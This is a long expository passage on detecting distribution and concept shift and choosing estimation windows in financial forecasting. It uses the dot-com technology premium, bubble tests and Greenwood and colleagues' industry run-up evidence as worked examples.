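Under a common rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 indicates stability and one above 0.25 indicates a major change, so this case would raise an alarm.

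The rule ignores sample size. When nothing has changed, the average PSI is about (number of buckets − 1) × (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sample sizes. With ten buckets and 100 observations in each sample, that is 0.18, well above the rule's cutoff for a stable distribution. The index also measures extreme values poorly. In the table, ratios of 5 and 50 fall into the same top bucket, and adding a bucket that was empty in the old data makes the index infinite.

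The population stability index (PSI) of the technology flag depends on whether the modeler counts companies or weights them by market value. If a fifth of all companies are technology companies in both periods, the PSI by count is zero, whatever their shares have returned. By market value, technology rose from 13.3% of the S&P 500 at the end of 1997 to 29.9% at the end of 1999, which gives a PSI of 0.17. In the second week of March 2000 the share was 35%, which gives a PSI of 0.27 relative to the end of 1997.

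With a baseline of 10%, roughly technology's weight in June 1994, the population stability index (PSI) would have passed the 0.25 alarm level by the end of 1999. That is almost exactly at the peak, but the timing is a coincidence. The market-value version gives some warning because a company's market value depends on its share price, so a technology flag weighted by market value partly measures valuation. Between the end of 1999 and the end of 2000, technology's weight dropped to 21.9%, but the PSI for that change was only 0.03.

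### A classifier that separates old inputs from new

Tests that check one input at a time can miss a change in how the inputs are related. Suppose half of all companies are technology companies and half are expensive, both in the training window and now. In the training data the two traits were unrelated, but now every technology company is expensive and no other company is. Each input has the same distribution as before, so neither test detects the change.

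A modeler can detect this change by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones:

1. Label every old example 0 and every new example 1, leaving out the outcomes.
2. Train a classifier on half of the data to predict the label.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half. If old and new examples are equally common and nothing has changed, it should be right about 50% of the time.

In this case the best rule is to answer "new" for expensive technology companies and for cheap companies outside technology. It is right for all the new examples and half the old ones, so its accuracy is 75%. With 200 held-out examples, an accuracy above about 57% is significant at the 5% level.

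The classifier can also succeed by detecting changes that don't matter. Inflation and ordinary growth raise companies' sales in dollars, so including those sales in the inputs helps the classifier separate 1992 from 2001, even if the increase has no effect on the model's errors.

### The experiments in Failing Loudly

In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared such methods on two collections of labeled images, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. They altered the test images, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing many images of one class, and recorded how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level, using between 10 and 10,000 new images.

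The best method ran each image through a classifier already trained to recognize the objects, then applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each of the ten class probabilities rather than to the pixels. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) had proposed testing a model's predictions in this way. A digit image has 784 pixels, so testing every pixel requires a much stricter threshold than testing ten probabilities.

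| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Separate tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier for old and new images | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The table gives the percentage of changes that each method detected. The size of the change mattered as much as the method. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large changes but only 14% of small ones. Even with 10,000 images, the detection rate for small changes was only 54%.

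*Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) suggests that these rankings are less general, because it found that the statistical tests behave differently from one dataset to another. It proposed adapting the significance level to each dataset. Most methods also have a practical drawback, according to *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They repeat a calculation over the entire training sample for every test, and using only part of that sample makes them less effective.

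Rabanser and colleagues also found that the tests could detect changes that did no harm. In one collection of photographs, the old images showed objects from angles between 0° and 175° and the new ones from 180° to 355°. The tests detected the difference, but the model recognized the objects as accurately as before. The tests even detected a harmless difference between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed came from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right.

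### Why tests on inputs miss concept shift

An input test calculates a number from the inputs and raises an alarm if that number is too large. For n independent inputs,

chance of an alarm = sum of P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₙ) over all samples that trigger the test

The outcome y does not appear in this formula, so if P(x) stays the same, the chance of an alarm does too, no matter how much P(y given x) changes. A test with a 5% false alarm rate then has a 5% chance of raising an alarm even when the relation between x and y completely reverses. Collecting more inputs or using a more powerful classifier does not increase that chance.

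The Nasdaq beat the S&P 500 by 66 percentage points in 1999 and trailed it by 8 in 2001. Companies with the technology flag (T = 1) in 1999 still had it in 2001, so a monitor that counted technology companies would not have detected the reversal.

Testing the model's predictions instead of its inputs does not help. The model makes only two different predictions, so their distribution can change only if the proportion of technology shares changes. According to the 2018 paper on black box predictors, its method can sometimes detect concept shift. This can happen only when the inputs also change, because a fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* leaves concept shift out of its comparison because detecting it requires outcomes.

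### Valuations before the crash

If the model had also used valuations, a monitor would have had more evidence of a change. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) reports that the market's price relative to ten years of earnings averaged 18.3 across its US industry data from 1926 to 2014, with a standard deviation of 7.6. Shiller's figure of 44 for December 1999 was about 3.4 standard deviations above that average.

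Technology shares were even more expensive. According to The Daily Upside's *Overenthusiastic or Appropriately Enthusiastic*, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large Nasdaq companies, traded at 60 times expected earnings in 2000, compared with 32 times when the article was written during the AI boom.

Whether such prices trigger an alarm depends on the training window. A modeler who compared the valuations of late 1999 with those of 1992–1998 would have found them outside the earlier range. But the window in the example runs to the end of 2000 and includes the peak. By January 2001 technology shares were already much cheaper, so their valuations fell within the range of the training data, and a monitor started then would have raised no alarm. The cumulative sum test failed for the same reason when a modeler based its settings on the whole window.

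A valuation alarm also does not indicate whether the next forecast will be too high or too low. An alarm at the start of 1999 would have correctly warned that a model fitted to the yearly gaps of 1992–1998 was about to fail. But the model's forecast of 4 points was 62 points too low, so anyone who sold technology shares because of the alarm would have missed their best year.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

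Several methods estimate a model's accuracy on new data before the outcomes are known, each using an assumption in place of the missing outcomes.

The first method estimates the new error by averaging the errors on the old examples, using the weights P_new(x) / P_old(x) introduced earlier. The estimate is right under covariate shift if every new kind of input also occurred in the old data. In the earlier example, the average squared error rose from 500 to 830. Reweighting would have predicted 550 and missed the other 280, which was due to concept shift.

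A second method assumes label shift in the narrow sense, so that each outcome still comes with the same distribution of inputs. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of the loans that will default and 10% of those that will not. On new loans it flags 24%. If q is the new default rate,

0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.24

so q is 20%. The classifier is right about 80% of the defaults and 90% of the other loans, and its estimated accuracy is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 90% = 88%. The calculation needs a classifier that flags defaulters at a different rate from other borrowers, because otherwise q drops out of the equation.

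The third method estimates accuracy from the probabilities the model assigns to its predictions. If the model assigns its predictions an average probability of 90% of being correct, the estimated accuracy is 90%. This holds only if the probabilities remain calibrated, meaning that predictions assigned a probability of 90% are still correct 90% of the time.

If P(x) has not changed, all three methods give the old accuracy. In the earlier mortgage example, the default rate among people with the same credit score rose from 6.8% to 13.8%. A model that predicted repayment for all of them would have been right 86.2% of the time, but each method would still have given an accuracy estimate of 93.2%.

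Rabanser and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, a change in the distribution can reduce accuracy by any amount, and nobody can calculate the new error without outcomes. Their solution is to label a few examples. They used the classifier that distinguishes old images from new ones to pick out the examples that looked most clearly new, then compared the model's answers on those with the true labels. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. The method works for photographs, which a person can label in seconds, but not for shares, because the label is next year's return, which is not yet known.

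### The regression behind explosive-price tests

Economists have also looked for signs of a bubble in the path of prices. The idea comes from a standard equation for the price of a share. If investors require a return of r per period, then

P(t) = E[P(t+1) + D(t+1)] / (1 + r)

where P is the price, D is the dividend and E is the expected value. One solution is the value of all future dividends, discounted at the rate r. But the equation also holds if the price contains an extra amount B that has nothing to do with dividends, as long as

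E[B(t+1)] = (1 + r) × B(t)

Investors pay for B only because they expect it to grow. If r is 1% a month, B must double about every 70 months on average, and it eventually makes up most of the price. A price that grows explosively while dividends do not may therefore be a sign of a bubble.

Phillips, Wu and Yu (2011), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, apply this idea with a regression of the price on its own previous value. With y for the logarithm of the price and Δy for its change over one period, the regression is

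y(t) = μ + δ × y(t−1) + φ₁ × Δy(t−1) + … + φₖ × Δy(t−k) + error

The terms with φ allow for short-term patterns in the changes. The number that matters is δ:

- If δ is below 1, the price tends to return to an earlier level.
- If δ is 1, the price follows a random walk, possibly with steady growth.
- If δ is above 1, the price is explosive, and its growth rate tends to rise with its level. With δ at 1.02 in monthly data, a departure from the starting path doubles about every 35 months.

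The test statistic is the estimate of δ minus 1, divided by its standard error. A bubble test looks for unusually high values of this statistic, although economists more often use the regression to test whether δ is below 1. The thresholds come from simulated random walks, because the ordinary table of t-values is wrong when δ is 1.

A single regression on the whole record can miss a bubble that has burst, because a rise followed by a collapse brings the price back toward its old level, which looks like a δ below 1. The Phillips, Wu and Yu test therefore starts with an early part of the record and repeats the regression each time it adds an observation. It detects an explosive period if the largest statistic exceeds a threshold, which is set higher to allow for the repeated testing. The period starts on the first date the statistic crosses its threshold and ends when it drops back below.

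Because every window starts at the same date, an early boom and crash remain in all the later regressions and can hide the next boom. In *Testing for multiple bubbles*, Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015) vary the start date as well. For each end date, their version runs the regression from every permitted start date and keeps the largest statistic. With 120 months of data and a minimum window of 24 months, this requires 4,753 regressions instead of 97. In a long history of the S&P 500, the new version identified the well-known booms and collapses, while the older version and a method based on cumulative sums found far fewer.

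### An alarm in 1995 for a crash in 2000

Phillips, Wu and Yu date the start of the Nasdaq's explosive period to mid-1995, nearly five years before the peak. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in the market more than a year later, in December 1996.

Selling technology shares on this signal would have been a mistake. Based on the yearly returns given earlier, the Nasdaq Composite ended 1995 at about 1,050. It rose nearly fivefold to its peak in March 2000, then fell to 1,114 at its lowest close, in October 2002. Even someone who waited until the end of 1995 to sell and bought back at that low would have paid more than the selling price.

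The test could not have predicted the date of the crash, because it measures how prices have grown so far. If a bubble has a 2% chance of bursting each month, however long it has already lasted, it will last another 50 months on average and has an even chance of surviving for about 34. Knowing when such a bubble started therefore does not help predict when it will end.

In the same example, the extra amount B must grow by 3.1% in every month that the bubble survives to give investors an average return of 1%:

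0.98 × 1.031 = 1.01

Investors who know about the bubble can then expect an ordinary return from holding the shares. The test would correctly identify the price as explosive, but the average return would give them no reason to sell.

An explosive price does not prove that investors are paying too much. The price can accelerate without a bubble if investors keep raising their estimate of future growth or lowering the return they require. Pastor and Veronesi's explanation of the Nasdaq's high prices depends on such changes.

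Recent applications have the same limits. *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) found speculative bubbles from December 2022 to January 2025 in the market and in all of the Magnificent Seven, a group of large US technology companies, except Apple. A closer analysis placed most of these price paths near the border between a random walk and explosive growth. *From Innovation to Speculation*, by the same economists, also found signs of a bubble in most of the seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia. Technology's share of the S&P 500 was nevertheless at a record in June 2026, 17 months after the period they studied.

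### Fama's objection and the record of industry run-ups

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. In his Nobel lecture he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". He argues that shares that have risen sharply do not, on average, have unusually low returns afterwards. People remember the booms that ended in crashes and forget those that did not.

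Greenwood and colleagues tested this claim on US industries from 1928 to 2012. They looked for industries whose shares had returned at least 100% over two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a return of at least 50% over five years, to leave out recoveries from earlier losses. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more from any point in the following two years.

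They found 40 such run-ups, of which 21 ended in a crash and 19 did not. Fama was right about the average return, which was 7% in the first year after the run-up and 0% over two years, about the same as the market. But this average combines two very different groups. Over two years, the industries that crashed lost 42% on average and the others gained 46%:

(21 × −42 + 19 × 46) / 40 ≈ 0

In their reply to Fama, Greenwood and colleagues therefore separate the average return from the chance of a crash. Across all industries and months, that chance was 14% in any two-year period. After a large run-up it was much higher:

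| Minimum run-up over two years | Episodes | Crashed within two years | Average two-year return relative to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | +3% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | +1% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% |

The chance of a further boom (a gain of at least 40% above the return on cash over two years) did not rise in the same way. It was 20% after run-ups of 50% and 18% after run-ups of 100%. At the two highest thresholds, average returns relative to the market were negative, but not significantly so.

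The technology industries show how hard it is to act on these figures. Software passed the 100% threshold in October 1992, near the start of the training window, and returned another 42% over the next two years without ever falling more than 8%. After it passed the threshold again in March 1999, it gained 59% over 11 months, then crashed and ended the two years down 36%. Computer hardware, which also passed the threshold in March 1999, more than doubled over the next 17 months, then fell 68%.

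The run-up gave a warning in March 1999, 21 months before the cumulative sum test raised an alarm. An investor who sold software shares then would have been worse off after one year but better off after two. Across all 21 crashes, the peak came an average of six months after the run-up reached 100%, and prices rose another 30% in the meantime.

### Features that distinguished the crashes

The second part of the reply to Fama concerns the information available to investors. Fama considered only past prices, but investors can also observe how volatile an industry's shares are and whether its companies are selling new shares. Greenwood and colleagues compared these features at the moment each US run-up reached 100%:

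| Feature | Run-ups that crashed | Run-ups that did not | t-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration: part of the two-year return added in the second year | 123 points | 91 points | 2.99 |
| Change in volatility rank over the past year | +9 points | −3 points | 2.61 |
| Extra return of younger companies | +5 points | −2 points | 2.46 |
| Companies issuing new shares | 34% | 22% | 2.17 |
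| Market price relative to ten years of earnings | 25.5 | 19.1 | 1.87 |
| Book value relative to market value | 0.29 | 0.44 | −1.75 |
| Sales growth | 29% | 23% | 1.04 |
| Trading volume rank | 67 | 70 | −0.67 |

Volatility and trading volume are ranked from 0 to 100 among all shares. The run-ups that crashed tended to be faster and more volatile than those that did not, with younger companies rising more than older ones and more companies selling new shares. Trading volume was high in both groups, so it did not help tell them apart.

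Testing 11 features on 40 episodes increases the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Dividing a 10% error rate among the 11 tests raises the required two-sided t-value to about 2.75, and only acceleration passes. Under a less strict correction, which allows about one in ten reported findings to be false, the first six features in the table pass.

The episodes are not independent either. The 21 crashes fall into about eight clusters by date, and the largest, in 1999 and 2000, includes four technology industries. Greenwood and colleagues adjust their standard errors for run-ups in the same calendar year, but this does not increase the number of booms in the sample.

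"Bubbles for Fama" also repeats its analysis on sectors in other countries from 1987 to 2012. Of 107 run-ups, 53 crashed, and the average return relative to the market over two years was 0%, as in the United States. Acceleration, rising volatility and high valuations were again more common before a crash. Many of these run-ups belonged to the same worldwide booms as the US ones, so they are only a partial check on the US results. The industries that crashed had older companies in the United States but younger ones abroad.

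Greenwood and colleagues conclude that several features predict both crashes and returns, which meets Fama's standard. They warn that betting against a bubble is still dangerous, because prices can rise for a long time before they fall. Over one year, their signals gave investors almost no advantage. Over two years or more, selling when a run-up showed the warning features produced better returns. But these tests have look-ahead bias, which means they use information from after the forecast date, because nobody in 1929 or 1999 knew which features would matter.

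The evidence is also weaker for the technology premium, because the features mainly predicted an industry's total return rather than its return relative to other shares. Run-ups tended to occur while the whole market was rising, and when an industry crashed, the market usually did badly too. Only rising volatility and the extra return of younger companies predicted US returns relative to the market on their own. A joint test of all the features gave a p-value of 0.103, just short of significance at the 10% level.

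## Choosing how much old data to keep

A modeler who suspects a regime change must decide how much of the earlier data to keep. If the technology premium has changed, old returns pull the estimate toward an outdated value, but without them the estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few recent months. In January 2003, common ways of making this choice gave forecasts of the technology premium from −15 to +7 percentage points a year. Most forecasts that used a long history were close to the premium's average over the following decade.

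### When outdated data improves an estimate

Suppose the monthly technology premium averaged μ₁ before a break and μ₂ after it. The modeler has n₁ months of data from before the break and n₂ from after it, and wants to estimate μ₂. The drop is δ = μ₁ − μ₂, and the monthly premium has standard deviation σ in both periods.

The mean squared error (MSE) of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. Bias is the amount by which the estimate is wrong on average, and variance measures how much it would differ from one sample to another. The two simplest choices have these errors:

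MSE with new data only = σ² / n₂

MSE with all data = [n₁δ / (n₁ + n₂)]² + σ² / (n₁ + n₂)

Old data adds the squared bias in the brackets but reduces the variance. Comparing the two formulas shows that using all the data gives the smaller error when

δ² < σ² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The right side is the squared standard error of the difference between the two averages. Old data therefore helps, even though it is wrong, as long as the true change is smaller than that standard error.

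The table applies the formulas to the end of 2002, with a break at the start of 2000. This gives 96 old months and 36 new ones, and σ is still 6 points.

| True drop, points a month | Squared bias, all data | Variance, all data | MSE, all data | MSE, new data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 0.27 | 2.39 | 1.00 |
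| 3 | 4.76 | 0.27 | 5.03 | 1.00 |

Keeping and discarding the eight years of old data work equally well if the average monthly return drops by 1.2 points, or 14 points a year. If the drop is smaller, keeping the data is better. The break-even drop shrinks as new data arrives. If the monthly drop is 1 point, the old data helps for the first 57 months after the break, and if it is 2 points, for the first nine months. If it is half a point, the old data always helps.

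Higher volatility after a break makes old data more useful, because each new month provides less information. The break-even drop rises from 1.2 points to 1.7 with the standard deviations measured earlier for 1992–1999 and 2000–2002. The measured drop was about 1.9 points, so even after the whole crash the case for discarding the 1990s data was weak.

A modeler can also keep the old data at a reduced weight. If w is the weight on the old average and 1 − w the weight on the new one, the smallest error comes from

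w = (σ²/n₂) / (δ² + σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₂)

For a drop of 2 points, w is 19%, and the mean squared error is 0.81 instead of 1.00. The best w is never exactly zero, however large the drop. Pesaran and Timmermann, in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that using pre-break data can also be best in regressions with several inputs.

These calculations assume that the modeler knows δ. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) points out that the date of a recent break may be easy to find, but its size is harder to estimate because there is little data from after the break. The measured drop also tends to exaggerate the true one, since its square exceeds δ² on average by the squared standard error. Correcting for this and using the measured volatilities gives the old average a weight of about 50% at the end of 2002. The forecast is then halfway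 between +0.8 and −1.1 points a month, or about −2 points a year.

*Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* studies models that predict a series from its own past values. In these models, the best amount of old data to keep depends on the size of the change, which of the model's parameters changed, and whether the series became more or less persistent.

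### Windows, forgetting and regimes

An expanding window uses all the data so far and weights each observation equally. Its estimates have the lowest variance of the common methods, but they adapt slowly. After ten years, one more year of data moves the average by only about a tenth of the gap between that year's value and the previous average, and the window never drops data from before a structural break.

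A rolling window contains only a fixed number of recent years. Data from before a break eventually drops out, but the oldest year in the window gets full weight while the year before it gets none. This matters when one year is extreme. The Nasdaq beat the S&P 500 by an average of 5.2 points a year over the four years to 2002, but trailed it by an average of 15.1 points over the last three of those years. Dropping 1999 caused that 20-point difference.

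Modelers can use the data to choose how much history to keep. Pesaran and Timmermann, in *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*, propose running cumulative sum tests in reverse, from the latest observation back toward the most recent break. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) compares the estimates from different windows. In its example, 250 old observations average X₁ and 250 new ones average X₂. The estimate from all 500 differs from the estimate from the new 250 by half of X₁ − X₂, and the modeler rejects the longer window if the square of that difference exceeds a threshold.

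Exponential forgetting reduces the weight of each observation by a constant factor λ for every year of its age:

estimate = (latest + λ × previous + λ² × the one before + …) / (1 + λ + λ² + …)

With λ at 0.8, an observation loses half its weight in about three years. In a long record, the weighted average is as precise as an equally weighted average of (1 + λ) / (1 − λ) = 9 years. These weights suit a premium that drifts a little every year, and the 2024 paper on known unknowns reports that the optimal weights for gradual change are close to them. They suit a sudden break less well, because data from before the break still has 51% of the weight three years later.

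A modeler can avoid choosing a single window length by fitting the model to the latest year, the latest two years and so on up to all 11, then averaging the forecasts. The latest year gets 27% of the total weight because it appears in every window, while 1992 appears only in the longest and gets less than 1%. The modeler doesn't have to specify a break date, but the average includes very short windows whose forecasts are mostly noise.

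James Hamilton's 1989 regime-switching model assumes that the market moves between a few hidden regimes, each with its own average and volatility. A computer estimates these values and the chance of switching in each period. After each new return, it updates the probability of each regime, much as Bayesian changepoint detection updates the probability of each run length. It first allows for a possible switch, then gives more weight to the regimes in which that return was more likely.

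The model's forecast is the average of the regimes' premiums, weighted by each regime's probability. Unlike a rule that keeps only recent data, the model can use old data from a period that resembles the present. It has no relevant data when the next regime is new, and each regime must occur several times before the model can estimate its average premium.

The forecast also depends on how the modeler defines the regimes. Suppose the modeler treats the quarters of 1992–1998 as calm and those of 1999–2002 as turbulent. The gap averaged 1.1 points a quarter in the calm regime and 1.0 in the turbulent one, although its standard deviation rose from 5.1 to 14.6. With a 5% chance of switching each quarter, the probability of the turbulent regime falls from nearly 100% at the end of 2001 to 54% a year later. This hardly affects the forecast, which is about +4 points a year in either regime. But if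 the modeler instead divides the record into a boom (1992–1999) and a bust (2000–2002), assumes that the bust is still under way and gives it a 25% chance of ending each year, the forecast is −8.4 points.

### The forecasts of January 2003

All the forecasts in this table use data from 1992 to 2002. The last column shows each forecast minus the actual average gap for 2003–2012, which was 4.7 points a year, so a positive error means the forecast was too high.

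| Method | Forecast premium, points a year | Error for the 2003–2012 average |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding window | +4.5 | −0.2 |
| Rolling window, 10 years | +3.9 | −0.8 |
| Rolling window, 5 years | +6.7 | +2.0 |
| Rolling window, 3 years | −15.1 | −19.8 |
| Exponential forgetting, λ = 0.8 | +1.5 | −3.2 |
| Exponential forgetting, λ = 0.5 | −5.3 | −10.0 |
| Average over windows of 1 to 11 years | +0.4 | −4.3 |
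| Reduced weight on data before 2000 | about −2 | about −7 |
| Regime-switching, calm and turbulent | about +4 | about −1 |
| Regime-switching, boom and bust | −8.4 | −13.1 |

Every forecast was far below the 2003 gap of 23.6 points. Over the decade, the methods that discounted old data fastest did worst. These results come from a single forecast date. A modeler who had compared the same methods in January 2000, just before the crash, would have preferred any of them to a short window that gave 1999 a large weight.

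A medium-length window suits some other data better. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) forecasts monthly US inflation from 1988 to 2017 and describes rolling windows of 10 to 20 years as a good choice. In the simulations of *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), choosing the window from the data reduced the typical error by at least 28% compared with using the full sample when the relation changed. When the relation stayed the same, the chosen window did almost as well as the full sample.

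A modeler can use old data for some parts of a model and not others. *Selective linear segmentation for detecting relevant parameter changes* (2024) presents a method that re-estimates only the parameters that seem to have changed at a break and uses older data for the rest. In the paper's analysis of a hedge fund index, the first regime ends in April 2000, a month after the Nasdaq's peak, but the method keeps some of the index's sensitivities constant beyond a break. In the technology example, a modeler could refit b on recent data and estimate a, the average return of other shares, from the full record.

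### An error bound with three terms

The best window also depends on the complexity of the model. Capponi and colleagues, whose paper dates from December 2025 and whose latest revision is from August 2026, prove an upper limit on a model's excess error, the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible prediction. Apart from constants, the limit is

excess error ≤ misspecification + statistical uncertainty + non-stationarity

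- Misspecification is the excess error of the best model of the chosen type. A straight line has a large one if the true relation is curved.
- Statistical uncertainty comes from fitting the model to limited data. For a linear model with d inputs and n observations, it is proportional to d / n at most.
- Non-stationarity is the largest distance between today's distribution and that of any period in the training window. The distance is the biggest difference in the probability of any single event. If a monthly loss of more than 10% had a 5% chance in 1997 and has a 20% chance now, the distance is at least 0.15.

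A more complex model reduces the first term and increases the second. A longer window reduces the second but can increase the third. In the simple model of the technology premium, the second term corresponds to estimation error and the third to the difference between the old premium and the new one.

The proof assumes that returns are bounded and that data are independent between periods. The third term depends only on the most unusual period in the window, so one strange month can raise the upper limit as much as ten strange years. A matching lower limit shows that no method can avoid this kind of error in the worst case, though some market changes may do less harm.

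### How drift shortens the best window

An example in the paper has one observation per period and an outcome that follows

y = c × x + γ × sin(2πx) + noise

The slope c changes by η each period, and γ is the size of a fixed curve. A modeler can fit a straight line, which misses the curve, or a flexible model that can follow it. For a window of k periods, and again leaving out constants, the limits are

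straight line: γ² + 1/k + kη

flexible model: 1/k^(2/3) + kη

In both, the last term grows with the window. The best window is about 1/√η for the line and 1/η^(3/5) for the flexible model. Substituting these with γ at 0.2 gives the following values:

| Drift per period, η | Best window, line | Best window, flexible | Error limit, line | Error limit, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 251 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
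| 0.01 | 10 | 16 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

When drift is slow, the flexible model has enough relevant data to learn the curve, so it has the lower error limit. When drift is a hundred times faster, both windows shrink and the line does better, even though it is the wrong shape. These values illustrate the pattern but are too rough to use for choosing a real window.

Capponi and colleagues found the same pattern in US industry returns. They compared a linear model fitted to the latest 64 months with a random forest (an average of many decision trees) fitted to all earlier data. In the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2008, the linear model was more accurate for over half of the industries.

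### Selecting the model and the window together

Since nobody knows the drift in advance, Capponi and colleagues choose among fitted models by their past errors. Each month they fit random forests and three kinds of regularized linear model to windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 months and to the full history. They fit the models on 80% of each month's trading days and compare them on the other 20%.

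A comparison of two candidates has to look back over some period, and old comparisons can be stale too. For each possible look-back period, the procedure calculates the average difference between the candidates' squared errors and then two costs:

1. The cost of limited data is a margin of error for that average.
2. The cost of stale data is the largest disagreement with any shorter look-back period, after subtracting both margins of error.

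The procedure uses the period with the lowest score. Suppose candidate B was better by 2 units over the last year, with a margin of error of 1, but candidate A was better by 1 unit over five years, with a margin of 0.4. The two results differ by 3 units, which exceeds the combined margins by 1.6. The five-year period's score is its margin plus this excess, or 2.0, while the one-year period's score is just its margin, 1.0. The procedure therefore uses the one-year period and chooses B. If the one-year margin were 2.5, the difference would exceed the combined margins by only 0.1, and the procedure would choose A.

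A tournament applies this test to all the candidates. The computer draws one at random and compares it with every other remaining candidate. Those that beat it advance to another round. If none does, the drawn candidate wins. The number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. Comparing errors on the same days cancels some of the noise that affects both models.

The comparison days come from the same months as the training days, so a candidate fitted to recent months has an advantage when scored on those months. The final scores do not have this problem because they use only data from later months.

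### Results for 17 industries

The test on 17 US industries uses 129 inputs, including economic indicators, earlier industry returns and the returns of portfolios sorted by company characteristics. None of the industries consists only of technology companies, and the closest is machinery and business equipment.

Over the whole period, the adaptive procedure's R² was 14% higher than that of the best fixed window. The fixed windows in the table are the periods of data used to compare candidate models, so each fixed-window method could still select a model fitted to a shorter or longer history.

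| Method | R², 1990–2016 | R², 2001 recession | Monthly Sharpe ratio, 2001 recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive procedure | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.57 |
| All history | 0.043 | 0.117 | 0.56 |
| 128 months | 0.041 | 0.123 | 0.47 |
| 32 months | 0.022 | 0.096 | 0.31 |
| Cross-validation on 36 months | 0.035 | 0.071 | 0.37 |
| Regime-switching model | −0.026 | 0.081 | 0.40 |

Capponi and colleagues write that data from the 1990s was uninformative after March 2000 and that their adaptive procedure shortened its look-back period. Their results for the 2001 recession make that hard to accept in full. The method that used all history nearly matched the adaptive procedure, while the two methods limited to about three years of data did clearly worse than both.

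Long look-back windows can do well in a crisis, perhaps because recent returns are then so volatile that a longer window gives steadier comparisons, and perhaps because a long history may include an earlier crisis that resembles the present one. The best fixed window was 32 months in the 1990 recession, 128 months in 2001 and the full history in 2008. The 2001 result covers only May to October of that year, so the small differences between the best-performing windows could easily be due to chance.

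The regime-switching model had only two regimes, with a fixed linear relation in each. Its estimated regimes followed market volatility somewhat, with correlations mostly between 0.12 and 0.32. But it had to estimate all 129 coefficients separately for each regime, and at the start of the 1990 recession it had less than three years of data. Its R² in that recession was −0.441.

The profits in the paper depend on a very low trading cost. The paper divides an annual cost of 0.04% by 252 trading days and applies the result to each day's trades. The adaptive portfolio trades about 12 times its value each month, which at that rate costs about 0.02% a year. At 0.05% of every dollar traded, the same trades would cost about 7% a year. The adaptive procedure would still trade less than the fixed-window methods, so higher costs would not help them catch up.

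### The dispute over model size

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argue that linear models for timing the stock market perform better as the number of inputs grows, even far beyond the number of observations. They turn 15 inputs into thousands by passing random combinations of them through sine and cosine functions.

A model with more coefficients than observations can fit its training data exactly in many ways. The method chooses a fit with small coefficients, which, like the regularization described earlier, keeps the forecasts from becoming extreme. The argument assumes that the relation between inputs and returns stays the same. Kelly and Malamud acknowledge in later work that financial markets are probably non-stationary and call for research on the problem.

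Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, examine what happens when that relation changes. For independent inputs, they show that the strategy's expected return is proportional to

sum over inputs of (old coefficient × new coefficient)

If the coefficients of two inputs are 2 and 1 in both periods, the sum is 2×2 + 1×1 = 5. If they change to 1 and −2, the sum is 2×1 + 1×(−2) = 0, and trading on the model earns nothing on average, however much data it was fitted to. Very large models limit the error that such a change adds directly. With 50 coefficients per observation and no penalty, only 2% of the squared change in the coefficients adds to the prediction error, but the model also misses 98% of the signal in the new data.

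They then repeated the market-timing test with 600 inputs and only 12 months of data for each fit. With the original study's settings, the average return was 7.24% a month in 2005–2019 and 0.52% in 1975–1989. These percentages are a poor measure of the strategy's quality because it takes large positions. Over the full sample, its annual Sharpe ratio was at most about 0.3, compared with 0.44 for the US market from 1926 to 2020, and its annual volatility exceeded 100%.

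Another weakness was the choice of settings, one of which controls how sharply the sine and cosine functions bend. An investor who chose the value that had worked best in the previous 15 years would have earned an average of 6.51% a month, about half the 13.12% from choosing it in hindsight. With a stronger penalty, a plain linear model using the 15 original inputs returned 6.40%, against 5.75% for the large model.

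Coqueret and Laguerre also generated artificial returns in which the estimated relation held. The large model earned much more on these than on real returns, which supports the view that changing relations are part of the problem. Nagel argues that the large model amounts to a simple trend-following strategy, and two other studies find that adding a constant to the inputs reverses the benefit of size. These last two objections are unrelated to changing relations.

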